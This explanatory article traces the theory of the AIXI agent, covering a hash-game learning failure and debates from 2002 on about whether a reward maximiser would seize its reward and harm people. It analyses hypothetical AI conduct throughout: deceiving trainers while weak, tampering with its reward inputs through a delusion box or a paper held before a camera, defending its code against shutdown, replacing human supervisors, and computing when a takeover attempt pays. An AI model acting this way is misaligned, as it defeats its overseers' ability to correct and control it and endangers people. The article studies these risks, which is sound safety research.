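*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a game in which the need for proof might cost AIXItl money. In each round the agent sees a random-looking 512-bit string h and presses either button 1, which pays a dollar, or button 0, which pays nothing. It then sees a 256-bit string s that the hash function SHA-512 turns into h. Computing h from s is quick, but finding s from h is, as far as anyone knows, hopeless in practice.

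The strings have no effect on the payment, so the agent should keep pressing 1. A program that always does so is very short and fast. If AIXItl did as well as the best program within its limits, it could not lose this game.

The post predicts, without proof, that AIXI will do well, pressing button 1 most of the time. After many rounds, the dominant explanation of AIXI's history is that every h is the hash of a random s and that pressing button 1 brings reward. This explanation needs 256 bits per round to specify s and none for h, which can be computed from s. In the current round AIXI has not yet seen s, but it can try all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities and confirm that one of them produces h.

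AIXItl cannot carry out this search unless t is enormous. It also cannot assume that a suitable s exists, because there are 2⁵¹² possible strings h and at most 2²⁵⁶ of them are hashes of a 256-bit string. A program that based its claim on the usual explanation without checking h would overstate its expected reward after any history that ended in one of the other strings. AIXItl would reject this program because it accepts only programs that provably never overstate their expected reward after any history.

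The admitted programs have to rely on explanations that treat the current round as an exception, in which h is just a random string. They can confirm that such an explanation fits by writing out h in full. The exception could leave the reward on button 1 or move it to button 0 for this round. The first version seems simpler, but on some universal Turing machines the second might have the shorter program and therefore more weight. A program that presses 0 could then have the highest provable claim.

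When AIXItl presses 0, it receives nothing and sees an s showing that h was a hash. But the next round has a new h, and the supposed exception moves to that round. The relative weight of the two versions stays the same however often the agent plays, so the agent never learns to correct the mistake.

A reader of the post objected that AIXItl should cope, because the connection between h and s is irrelevant to the connection between buttons and payments. If it failed here, the reader argued, it would also fail if h and s were just noise. But the universal prior favours explanations that compress the observations, even when those observations have nothing to do with reward. The noise case is different because a single explanation covers every round, including the current one, and a program can confirm it by writing out the strings. The same explanation fits the hash game, but there it needs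 768 bits for each completed round, while the hash explanation needs 256. After ten rounds it is 5,120 bits longer, far more than an exception should take to describe, so its weight is negligible.

The reply in the thread argues that AIXItl treats its failure to prove that the latest h is a hash as if a reliable test had shown that h was not a hash. Such a result would make it reasonable to suspect that the game had changed and to stop relying on earlier rounds.

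This explains how past payments could lose their influence, but it doesn't show that AIXItl will press 0. It would press 0 if the version with reversed payments had the shorter program, and the post says only that it might. Reversing the payment would probably take extra bits on most machines, in which case AIXItl would press 1 and collect its dollar. Even so, if the post is right about which claims AIXItl can prove, its choice depends on an arbitrary feature of the universal machine rather than how often button 1 has paid.

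The post attributes the problem to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not been able to work out. A person would assume that the new h is a hash because all the earlier ones were. AIXItl's programs may not raise their claims on that basis, because a pattern in past rounds is not a proof. (An earlier challenge to AIXItl, from 2003, used the Prisoner's Dilemma and concerned the agent's knowledge of itself.)

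### Early judgements of its practical value

Researchers who hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) discussed AIXItl on the AGI mailing list in 2002 and 2003, and Hutter later published extracts as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, found the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically". He explained that AIXItl tries every program up to a given length before acting, so it was not a good way to build a real system. He also said that AIXItl was provably as intelligent as any program of bounded length, apart from constant factors, but he left out the condition about proofs.

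Goertzel still thought the theory highly significant. He argued that if intelligence means maximising some function of a system's behaviour, then Hutter had shown that creating it is basically a problem of using memory and computing time efficiently. He added that people who reject this kind of definition have no reason to accept the conclusion.

Another participant thought that the demand for computing power "isn't as bad as it seems". The participant suggested that the exponent could in practice be small enough for at least human-level AGI on silicon, although the computing power needed would eventually rise steeply. This was a personal estimate, given without a calculation. In AIXItl the exponent is the program length l, and even with l at 60 bits, the computer assumed above would take 13 days to choose each action. The estimate could be right only if it applied to a different algorithm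 or if a program of a few dozen bits could match a human.

Hutter's assessment was close to Goertzel's. He thought AIXItl could be used directly, at best, in toy environments. He suggested replacing the blind search for programs and proofs with cleverer methods, such as genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers, but admitted that this seemed to move the AI problem to a different level without solving it in practice. He still considered it progress to have reduced the problem to "(mere) computational questions".

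He also saw that those questions might have no good answer. Evolution has performed an enormous amount of computation, and human genes may store results that guide our reasoning and that a short algorithm could not rediscover in a reasonable time. In that case, he wrote, it would be impossible in principle to derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition of AI.

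## The argument that AIXI would kill people, from 2003 on

In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued on the AGI mailing list that an AI trained by reward could appear to learn good behaviour and then wipe out humanity. He said that people could use AIXI's exact definition to test their intuitions about this. He was arguing mainly with Goertzel, who expected to learn about AI morality by building an AI and teaching it.

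### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Goertzel

Yudkowsky had already had a similar argument with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In a message that Yudkowsky answered in *Re: FAI and SSSM* (2002), Hibbard wrote that the key to human safety was to control the values that reinforce learning in superintelligent machines. By Yudkowsky's account, when he explained why reward alone was not enough, Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had forgotten about temporal credit assignment, a method for working out which earlier action earned a later reward.

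Yudkowsky thought that Hutter could not escape criticism like this by promising another feature, as someone proposing an informal design could, because AIXI's equation is complete. He therefore called AIXI an "acid test of your intuitions". If someone intuitively approved of AIXI, and Yudkowsky could show that it would be a disaster, then that person's intuitions were not a safe guide to other designs. Three years later, in *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) still considered Hutter's the only AI proposal rigorous enough to rule out such escapes.

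Goertzel had proposed to give AI systems values through both explicit programming and teaching by experience. On the mailing list he agreed that AI morality was a deep problem with no obvious answer. But he was unsure whether researchers needed a systematic theory of it to proceed safely, or knew enough yet to formulate one. He expected to find out by experimenting with AGI systems. He also thought Yudkowsky had not ruled out a significant chance that an AI would turn out well by accident.

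Yudkowsky answered that experiments might not reveal the need for a theory until it was too late. He imagined a programmer who believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that AI systems improve at a steady rate or slower. The programmer builds an entirely selfish AI, teaches it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it when it does not cooperate. The AI is still weak and gets most of its information from the programmer, so it cooperates, as the programmer's theory predicts.

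In Yudkowsky's story, the AI later becomes far more intelligent than the programmer expected and works out that it has no need to trade with humans. It has also learned what deception is, because the programmer could not explain why cooperation is useful without explaining deception. It tells the programmer that it has found a theory of shared prosperity, then offers to design a better antibiotic if it may experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has turned the solar system into material for computing. Yudkowsky called this a silent failure because everything the programmer saw beforehand was as expected.

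Yudkowsky then proposed a test. If he could show that Goertzel had failed to notice that his teaching strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity, Goertzel would accept that he was not yet ready to create an AI more capable than humans, but could continue his work on Novamente. Goertzel replied that he had not thought very hard about AIXI and had no time to do so that week. He said that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments meant little for what his team would notice about Novamente, which they understood far better.

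The test was fair to anyone who relied on reward alone, because AIXI does too. It was a weaker objection to Goertzel, who also planned to program some values directly. Yudkowsky's story was about a hypothetical selfish AI, and he did not derive a catastrophe from AIXI's equation in his message. He also said that his strongest claim, that nobody could get AI morality right by accident, rested on an unpublished theory that would take a book to explain.

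Goertzel kept to a middle position in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). He and Pitt thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI, but they denied that the only choices were to hold back AGI development or plunge ahead recklessly.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky and later writers have given several versions of the argument that AIXI would kill people. Most of them use these premises:

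1. Only reward makes one future better than another for the agent.
2. The agent can outplan people.
3. People control the reward or could interrupt it, or they hold resources that would help the agent secure it.
4. Nothing in the agent's objective counts against harming them.

AIXI's equation ranks futures only by the sum of their rewards, so it contains no restraint on causing harm. Adding one would require changing the equation or making harm reduce the reward.

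The equation only partly supports the claim that AIXI can outplan people. AIXI considers every sequence of actions up to its horizon and has unlimited computing power, so it always finds a plan with the highest expected reward under its forecasts. But its forecasts depend on what it has experienced. If AIXI has only played Pac-Man, and nothing in its percepts reveals an outside world, it has no reason to plan against anyone. Its plans also depend on which actions it can take. An AIXI connected only to a screen would have to act through the people who read it, as the selfish AI did with its antibiotic.

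Hutter intended people to control the reward, but whether they do depends on what happens in the world. If a supervisor presses a reward button only for good work, the agent would get more reward by holding the button down itself. The supervisor would probably try to take the button back, which would make the supervisor a threat to that reward.

Critics have objected that Hutter's formalism has no action for rewiring the agent's inputs. They pointed out that AIXI never decides to maximise something else, just as a program searching for a proof never decides to prove an easier theorem. This is true, but an agent can seize its reward without changing its goal. Suppose a robot gets reward whenever its camera shows a happy puppy. In a bare laboratory, the best it can do is follow the puppy around. If it also has a printer and some tape, it can tape a picture of a happy puppy over the camera.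 The robot has the same goal in both cases, and taping up the picture is another action that leads to reward.

The version about resources does not require people to be a threat. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) listed Yudkowsky's claims and replied to them. One claim is that an AI that maximises paperclips does not need to hate people to hurt them, because their bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips, and leaving them alive would mean making fewer.

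AIXI differs from a paperclip maximiser if its reward has an upper limit. Once it gets the highest possible reward in every cycle, more matter is useful only for making that reward more secure, for instance as spare power or defences. Without an upper limit, the agent always has a use for more matter. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of extra chips to store more digits of an enormous reward.

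Even if all four premises hold, the argument also requires that killing people bring more expected reward than every alternative, including deceiving them, paying them, hiding from them or doing the work they asked for. An attempt could fail, and people would then probably switch the agent off. People also run power stations and repair computers, so an agent that still depended on them would lose reward by killing them. The case for killing is stronger if the agent can replace human labour and is likely to succeed. A long horizon can also strengthen it, because there is more future reward to protect.

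These are estimates about particular circumstances, and they do not come from the equation. Carl Shulman, who was sympathetic to Yudkowsky's argument, wrote that nobody had offered a proof of what AIXI would do in the real world.

### Why human selfishness is a poor guide

Yudkowsky warned that purely pragmatic selfishness is not human at all, though people who imagine a selfish AI may picture a selfish person. He said he knew enough evolutionary psychology to find such selfishness terrifying.

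A selfish person usually has other motives too. Someone who cheats customers may still love his children, feel ashamed when he is caught, and be unable to watch a stranger suffer. Humans evolved in groups where such feelings helped them keep allies and raise children, and we still have them when they bring us no advantage. They give us a reason to spare someone even when we could get away with harming them. AIXI has no such reason, so if it treats people well only because they control its reward, it has no motive to continue once they lose control.

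People also care about things they will never experience, such as events after their own death. A mailing-list post, *Re: decision theory papers* (2002), argues from this example that a formal model of people's objectives must cover the state of the environment as well as the information they receive from it. AIXI's objective covers only the rewards it receives up to its horizon. Even if someone rewarded it for keeping people alive until the last cycle, it would not care what happened to them afterwards.

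Teaching cannot give AIXI these concerns. A child who grows up among kind people may come to value kindness for its own sake, but AIXI's experience changes only its forecasts, not what it maximises. Goertzel's plan to teach an AI morality could therefore make AIXI behave well only by rewarding good behaviour. The plan might achieve more with a system whose values can change with experience.

Yudkowsky doubted that such a system would acquire human morality by itself. In his view, morality depends on a long string of information that designers would have to copy from existing humans or recreate by repeating human evolution with infeasible precision. He thought an AI that merely spared us would be almost as hard to build. This was part of his unpublished theory, but the case against AIXI does not depend on it, because AIXI's objective is explicit in its equation.

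### Good behaviour in training

The failure in Yudkowsky's story gives no warning because an agent that values people and an agent that values only reward can behave in the same way. Suppose a supervisor gives each kind of agent a probability of 1/2. If both kinds are equally likely to behave well, both probabilities stay at 1/2 even after a thousand days of good behaviour. To find out which kind the agent is, the supervisor would have to see it in a situation where harming people would increase its reward, and by then it might be too late to correct it.

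Yudkowsky made a related point to Hibbard in 2006. A young AI cannot do the most extreme things its trainers would object to, so they never get to correct it for doing them. Once it is powerful enough to do them, the trainers' disapproval has too little influence to stop it. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar change in an AI that gets reward for playing chess. The AI gets the most reward by playing well while it is weak, but if it becomes strong enough to kill everyone and then alter its own reward undisturbed, it gets more by doing that.

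AIXI has unlimited computing power from its first cycle, so it never becomes a better planner. Only its knowledge of the environment changes, and perhaps the range of actions open to it. An inexperienced AIXI may not know that its reward comes from a button, or that people will object if it takes the button.

AIXI might therefore try to seize its reward too early, fail, and alert its supervisors. This could happen because AIXI explores whenever it expects exploration to increase its reward. The supervisors would get no such warning if AIXI learned before its first attempt that people would stop it. It could learn this from books or conversations as well as from punishment.

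### Rewarding the agent for human welfare

AIXI's equation does not restrict what the reward depends on. The list Caplan answered begins with the orthogonality thesis, the claims that intelligence can serve any compact goal and that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan agreed with the second claim, but found the rest too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed.

AIXI illustrates the thesis because its equation works the same way whether the agent gets reward for winning at chess, making paperclips or keeping people healthy. If its reward reliably rose and fell with human welfare, AIXI would use all its planning ability to protect people, but it would still be indifferent to their welfare in the sense used here.

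Hibbard had proposed something like this in 2001. Machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with these values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

Hibbard replied that such a machine would recognise expressions better than any human and would certainly not mistake a molecule for a face. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would not be making a mistake, because it would be maximising what counts as happiness under its code. The pictures look foolish to us because we know what the programmers wanted.

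Hibbard also pointed to a revised design from 2004, in which the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. In a further reply, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had not shown a general problem with reinforcement learning and had relied on examples of systems that fail trivially.

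Yudkowsky wrote that he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example of a similar problem, but that introducing it would have taken far too much space. The AIXI example addresses part of Hibbard's complaint. Suppose a perfect recogniser watches people and sends AIXI a reward that depends on how happy they are. AIXI could earn this reward by making people happy, but it could also cut the wire from the recogniser and attach a source that always sends the maximum reward. A better recogniser would not be fooled by pictures of smiling faces, but it could not prevent AIXI from cutting the wire. Ring and Orseau later modelled this formally, with a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its own inputs.

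If AIXI could not reach the recogniser or the wire, making people happy could be its best plan, so this does not show that every agent that learns from reward must fail. But no choice of reward makes AIXI value happiness itself. In 2012 Yudkowsky explained that one can adapt Hutter's equation to maximise anything the agent can calculate from its percepts, but not a quality of the world outside those percepts. His simple test case was an agent that tries to make gliders, small moving patterns in a simulated world called Life. He considered it an unsolved problem to specify such an agent without fixing in advance how it must represent its world.

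### What Hutter has said about seizure of reward

Hutter accepted part of the argument early. His warning that an agent might manipulate or threaten its teachers also appears in his 2005 book, where he added that any intelligence greater than ours could manipulate us. He regarded this as a general social problem that successful AI would cause, rather than a defect particular to AIXI.

Hutter then considered agents without people to manipulate, such as those whose rewards serve their survival. Such an AIXI might hack its reward directly, but he expected that it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to most humans avoiding hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

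A robot that gets reward for having a charged battery could alter the sensor to always report a full one. If it then stopped charging, it would soon shut down and receive no more reward. An agent with a long horizon would avoid this, provided it understood that a flat battery would end its rewards.

But this is only a reason to hack carefully. The robot could first secure a reliable power supply, then alter the sensor and keep charging. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because many people refuse drugs for the sake of their families or work, and AIXI has no such concerns. Hutter did not apply the comparison to agents whose reward comes from humans, which he had already accepted might use threats.

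Hutter reportedly said after a talk in 2010 that he could prove in some cases, but not all, that AIXI would not hack its reward. In 2012 he still treated the behaviour of pure reward maximisers as an open question.

In 2005 Hutter thought AIXI would probably resist hacking its reward, at least when no humans controlled it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he co-wrote with Cohen and Vellambi in 2020, states that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks, "given its eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". This means that AIXI would eventually seize control of its reward, which does not by itself imply that it would kill anyone. The paper also warns that AGI presents dangers that narrow AI does not, and proposes a different agent.

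### The 2012 dispute over Hutter's views

Yudkowsky claimed in 2012 that Hutter had accepted the whole argument, having realised after discussions with the Singularity Institute's staff that AIXI would "kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". He was replying to Holden Karnofsky, a critic of the institute who had suggested that developers could build AI as a tool instead of an agent. Yudkowsky argued that safe mathematics is no easier to write for a tool. He described Hutter as one of the few AI designers who had defined their systems precisely enough to see what they would do.

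A reader who knew Hutter slightly asked him whether this was true. Hutter answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." He allowed the reader to correct the record.

Yudkowsky agreed that the reader should publish the denial, and accepted that he might have misremembered. He also said that Hutter tended to talk himself out of things and then need convincing again. As evidence that they had discussed the problem, he recalled that Hutter had responded with a variant of AIXI, which Yudkowsky called the Azathoth Equation. This agent discounts future rewards so steeply that it stays in its box and presses its button as long as it expects no one to disturb it in the next five seconds.

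Shulman remembered overhearing a conversation between Yudkowsky and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another researcher in the field, that began with disagreement and ended with agreement. Because that conversation was with Schmidhuber, it does not confirm what Hutter said. Hutter's 2005 book shows he knew that agents might threaten people for reward, but this falls short of predicting that AIXI would kill its users.

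The attribution mattered because Yudkowsky was using Hutter as an example of a designer who had recognised the danger. It matters less for the argument itself, since Hutter's agreement would not show that killing people is the plan with the highest expected reward.

### What the agent would do after seizing its reward

Some critics accept that AIXI would seize its reward but doubt that it would then be dangerous. They expect it to sit and press its button. If every plan that includes pressing the button gives the same maximum reward, AIXI has no reason to do more than press. Such an agent would be useless to its owners and harmless to everyone else, though it might do a lot of damage while getting control of the button.

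Others have replied that the agent would still have to protect its future reward. Suppose it learns that an asteroid will destroy its hardware in ten years, and expects no reward after that. It would get more reward by deflecting the asteroid than by pressing the button until the impact. It might take over factories to build a rocket and then go back to its button. A person who plans to unplug the agent threatens its reward in the same way, and nothing in the equation would make the agent treat that person differently from the asteroid.

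The critics are right that two plans can be equally good if the reward has a maximum, but exact ties should be rare. The plans would have to give the same expected reward all the way to the horizon, and AIXI gives some weight to every program that fits its history, including some that predict someone will take the button away. AIXI also has no preference for rest, so it would make an enormous effort for a tiny increase in the probability of keeping its reward.

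That effort need not involve killing anyone. The agent could build a spaceship, leave Earth, and use solar power to keep pressing its button. It could also stay where it is and avoid alarming people, if any move against them was more likely to cause an interruption than to prevent one. The best plan depends on how likely each is to succeed.

The length of the horizon matters too. The agent in the Azathoth Equation plans only a few seconds ahead, so it has almost no reason to act against someone who may unplug it tomorrow, though it might still defend itself against someone already reaching for the plug. But the short horizon would also make it hopeless at chess or any other task that requires longer planning.

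The reply about the asteroid also assumes that AIXI can foresee that losing its hardware would end its rewards. In Hutter's model, the agent's program is outside the environment and nothing can damage it. Some critics therefore expect AIXI to keep pressing its button until the electricity runs out, because it does not know that the computer in front of it does its planning.

If these critics are right, AIXI would have no motive to kill people merely because they could unplug it. But it could still have a motive to remove people who might take away its reward button. When someone takes the button, AIXI keeps running but receives less reward, so it can learn from experience to prevent this, even if it never understands that it can die.

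## Formal models of agents that seize their own reward, from 2011 on

Yudkowsky and his critics had argued about wires, buttons and cameras without a shared model of them. Ring and Orseau supplied one in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They put several agents patterned closely on AIXI in an environment where an agent can rewrite its own percepts, and worked out which of them would do so.

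### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which produces percepts, and a "delusion box", which the percepts pass through before they reach the agent. One part of each action goes to the inner environment, and the other is a small program that the box runs on the percept. At first this program leaves percepts unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that always sets the reward to 1, the maximum. The inner environment does not receive the program, so nothing there can react to it.

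AIXI can face this choice without any change to its definition. The inner environment and the box together form a computable environment in which some of the agent's ordinary actions alter its input. This answers the critics who said that Hutter's formalism has no action for rewiring the agent's inputs. The agent does not know at the start that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider the box as probable as their argument requires.

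Let P be the probability that a box exists, and r the average reward per step that the agent expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, because even in a world without a box the reward cannot exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5 per step, the limit is 67%. At 0.8 it is 83%, and at 0.99 it is 99%. The derivation assumes the worst case: if the box does not exist, trying to use it yields nothing and honest work yields the maximum reward. In most environments the agent would switch before reaching the limit.

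The other agents in the paper plan as AIXI does, but they maximise something other than reward. The goal-seeking agent receives a single value of 1 when its observations show that it has achieved its goal, and each step of delay halves this value. Suppose real work would take ten steps, but the agent could program the box to display the same evidence in three. It would then use the box as soon as it thought the probability that such a box exists was above 2⁻⁷ (0.8%).

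The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next percept. A box that prints only zeros is much easier to predict than the real world. The agent would also make fewer mistakes learning that the environment contains a box than learning the rest of the environment, so it would find the box before it had finished learning to predict the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Percepts it has written itself are compatible with every environment that contains a box, so it has to leave the box alone to find out which of these it is in. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and expect that a version that has to learn the environment would behave similarly. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", and do not claim to have proved theorems.

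In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) compare agents that seize their own reward to drug addicts, and to the laboratory rats that pressed a lever wired to their brains until they stopped eating. Ring and Orseau thought the comparison fitted the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents better than the reward-seeking one. The first two have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them, while the reward-seeking agent can overwrite only its reward and still see and reason as well as before. It would be harder to stop than an addict because it could see someone coming to switch it off.

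### When the environment can change the agent's code

Nobody can switch off the agents described so far, so they lose nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau therefore also stored the agent's code in the inner environment, where it can be read and overwritten, and had an infinitely fast computer outside that environment run whatever code it found there.

They then compared the reward-seeking agent with a "survival agent", which gets 1 for every step on which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In the case they worked out, the environment can replace the agent's code only with the code of a "simpleton", which repeats one action forever and sets the box to show a reward of 0. An optimal agent with its original code sets the box to show 1. Its reward is 1 exactly when its code has survived, so it maximises the same quantity as the survival agent and behaves the same way.

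Once the agent controls the box, it no longer matters whether its supervisors meant the reward to encourage chess, nursing or anything else. People then affect its choices only if they can damage or protect its code. The equivalence is exact only in this special case, and only for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau thought it would hold more generally, and that a learning agent would approach the same behaviour.

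Their other agents face harder choices. The goal-seeking agent might look for somewhere safe before using the box, and could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Killing people would be a way of eliminating threats, but the model gives no reason to prefer that to hiding or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent needs to watch for danger, but watching means receiving percepts it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to protect its code, which it needs to choose well, but it keeps investigating because it learns nothing from survival alone.

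Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for AGI, because it behaves as its designers intended. But its objective, like AIXI's, does not include human welfare. It would experiment on people if it could learn more that way than by leaving them alone.

### Dewey's argument about the people who give the reward

The delusion box changes only what the agent receives. According to Muehlhauser and Hibbard's summary, Daniel Dewey argued, also in 2011, that AIXI-like agents will find and modify the parts of the environment that generate their rewards. On this argument, an agent that gets its reward from human users will try to replace them with a mechanism that gives reward more reliably.

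To the agent, a person with a reward button is a device that turns some events into reward. This device is less reliable than a switch that is always on, because people sleep, get distracted and change their minds about what deserves a reward. The formal argument therefore applies even to a contented supervisor who would never unplug the agent, whereas the informal argument usually treated the supervisor as a threat.

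Dewey's conclusion that the agent would replace people is about control of the reward, and it doesn't imply that the agent would kill them. The agent would have a reason to harm its former supervisors only if they might remove the switch or had something it needed.

Dewey put his case against reward maximisers in an appendix called "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly". In a newsgroup discussion by Tyler and Welch (2011), Curt Welch complained that Dewey had written a whole paper about reinforcement learning machines without once mentioning reinforcement learning. He nevertheless agreed with the appendix. (Dewey's own proposal was for agents that learn what to value.)

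Muehlhauser and Hibbard add that none of these results requires infinite computing power, since they also hold for versions of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. They call this kind of work exploratory engineering, comparing it to how physicists use known physical laws to calculate what future machines could do. Such analysis can show what follows from a design, but not whether anyone will build it.

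### A demonstration in a web browser

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a program that lets people watch simplified universal agents in a browser. In its wireheading demonstration, an agent explores a grid maze, looking for a dispenser that gives reward. The maze also contains a blue "self-modification" tile, and if the agent reaches it, every later percept carries the maximum reward.

The agent plans six steps ahead. It explores normally until the blue tile is within six steps, then gives up the search and heads straight for it. After that it does nothing useful, since every action now gives the same reward.

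This result adds very little to the definition. Aslanides designed the tile to give the maximum reward forever, and the agent's model evidently included this effect, since the agent headed for the tile before ever stepping on one. Any competent reward maximiser with that information would do the same. The maze contains nobody who could interrupt the agent or be hurt by it, and the agent has no need to defend its reward. An agent that sits idle in this maze might therefore act differently in a world where its reward could stop.

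The agent is also much simpler than AIXI, since it considers a limited class of mazes instead of every program and evaluates plans by sampling possible futures. The demonstration still shows why the horizon matters, because the tile does not affect the agent's behaviour until the agent is close enough for the tile to appear in a plan. Aslanides meant his software partly as an introduction for newcomers, and it is more useful for that than as evidence.

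### A box that shows a number and a camera that reads it

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already learned about the delusion box, and Aslanides included the blue tile in his agent's model. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) tried to explain how an agent would find out for itself that it can gain by intervening. Their central claim is that an agent can never separate "the message from the referent", that is, the reward from whatever the designers meant to reward.

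Their example sets aside the difficulty of saying what people want. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will learn how its actions affect the number and then improve the world.

The agent could explain its past rewards in two ways. On the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number that the camera sees. (Proximal means nearer to the agent.) As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit equally well. To separate them, the agent could hold up a piece of paper with a different number on it, as in this example:

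| Situation | Box shows | Camera sees | Distal hypothesis predicts | Proximal hypothesis predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper in front of the camera | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The test refutes the distal hypothesis. No such test could refute the proximal one, because the number reaches the agent only through the camera, so experiments can only push the agent towards intervening. Although the designers were honest about what they wanted and the box was always right, the agent has learned that a piece of paper can earn it as much reward as improving the world.

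### The six assumptions

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen went through the assumptions that lead from this example to a catastrophe. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. He illustrated this with an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to work out what earns reward. AIXI satisfies this assumption more fully than any person could, because it considers every program that fits its history.

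The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. AIXI's equation has this built in, so the agent explores whenever it expects exploration to increase its total reward. Cohen did not think the assumption had to hold for every advanced agent, and said he had designed one that violates it. But he expected normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

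Third, the agent must not consider the distal hypothesis vastly more plausible than the proximal one before testing them. Cohen thought a chess program would not meet this condition, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a hypothesis about planet Earth and a computer on it that evaluates chess games. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers needs little extra detail to form the proximal hypothesis.

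For AIXI, the difference in plausibility depends on program length. If the shortest program for the proximal hypothesis is 50 bits longer than the one for the distal hypothesis, the proximal hypothesis gets about 10⁻¹⁵ of the distal one's weight. If it is 5 bits longer, and these are the only two hypotheses considered, the agent gives the proximal one a probability of about 3%. Nobody can calculate the actual difference in length, which also depends on the choice of universal machine. This is the least certain step in applying the argument to AIXI, since the first two assumptions hold by definition.

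The fourth assumption is that the agent gives up little reward by testing. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 per step, has 1,000 steps left, and would have to give up one step's reward to run a test. If the proximal hypothesis is true and nobody interferes, the agent can earn 1 instead of 0.8 on each of the other 999 steps, a gain of 199.8. Testing therefore raises its expected reward if the proximal hypothesis has a probability above 0.4%. AIXI would run the test with a 5-bit difference but not with a 50-bit one. An agent with only five steps left could gain at most the 0.8 it gave up, so it would have no reason to test even a likely hypothesis.

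If these four assumptions hold, the agent tests the hypotheses and then tries to control what the camera sees. The fifth assumption is that the agent's actions are rich enough to let it gain power over the world and intervene. Messages to people might allow this, but chess moves probably would not. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in any winnable contest. Here the opponent is humanity, which would try to stop the agent.

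Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had already applied a similar argument to AIXI by name in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They consider the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If a program can simulate the world, AIXI's prior includes this hypothesis, and since it is true, it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If AIXI could then take over the world to control its reward, it would work out how and do it.

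Hutter's convergence theorem covers only the history that AIXI actually produces. AIXI will learn from experience to predict its ordinary rewards, but it may not learn what would happen if it took the keyboard. To predict that, it has to rely on its prior or run an experiment.

### Why the agent would compete with people

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explained why an agent that only wanted to show a camera the number 1 would endanger people. It would always try to make this outcome more certain. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce these risks. It would want to build a fortress around the camera, so it would compete with people "for every joule of usable energy on Earth".

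In the interview, Cohen gave the example that the agent would act to raise its probability of maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Over a million steps, this would add 0.9 to its expected total, slightly less than one step's reward. An agent with no preference for rest would still make the effort, using energy that people want for growing food.

In their earlier paper on unambitious AGI, Cohen and colleagues compared this danger to the way humans endanger many other species without ill will.

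The claim about every joule needs more than the six assumptions. It also requires that each additional unit of energy reduces the risk at least slightly, and that taking it from people does not create a greater risk. An agent that was nearly safe and doubted that it could win a war might leave people their share. Under the sixth assumption the agent would probably win, so the conclusion depends heavily on how large its advantage is.

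In 2022, Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that people would probably not survive if anyone used a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. Ten years earlier, Hutter had denied conceding that AIXI would kill its users and had said that such questions were mainly open. The 2022 conclusion still depended on assumptions, but by then he thought each of them was plausible.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

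How confident an agent must be of success before it tries to seize its reward depends on how much it can earn by obeying. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.8 per step by obeying, for a total of 800. An attempt at seizure takes 10 steps, during which the agent earns nothing. If the attempt succeeds, the agent gets 1 on each of the remaining 990 steps, and if it fails, it gets nothing more. With a success probability of p, the attempt has an expected reward of 990p, which is more than 800 only if p is above about 81%.

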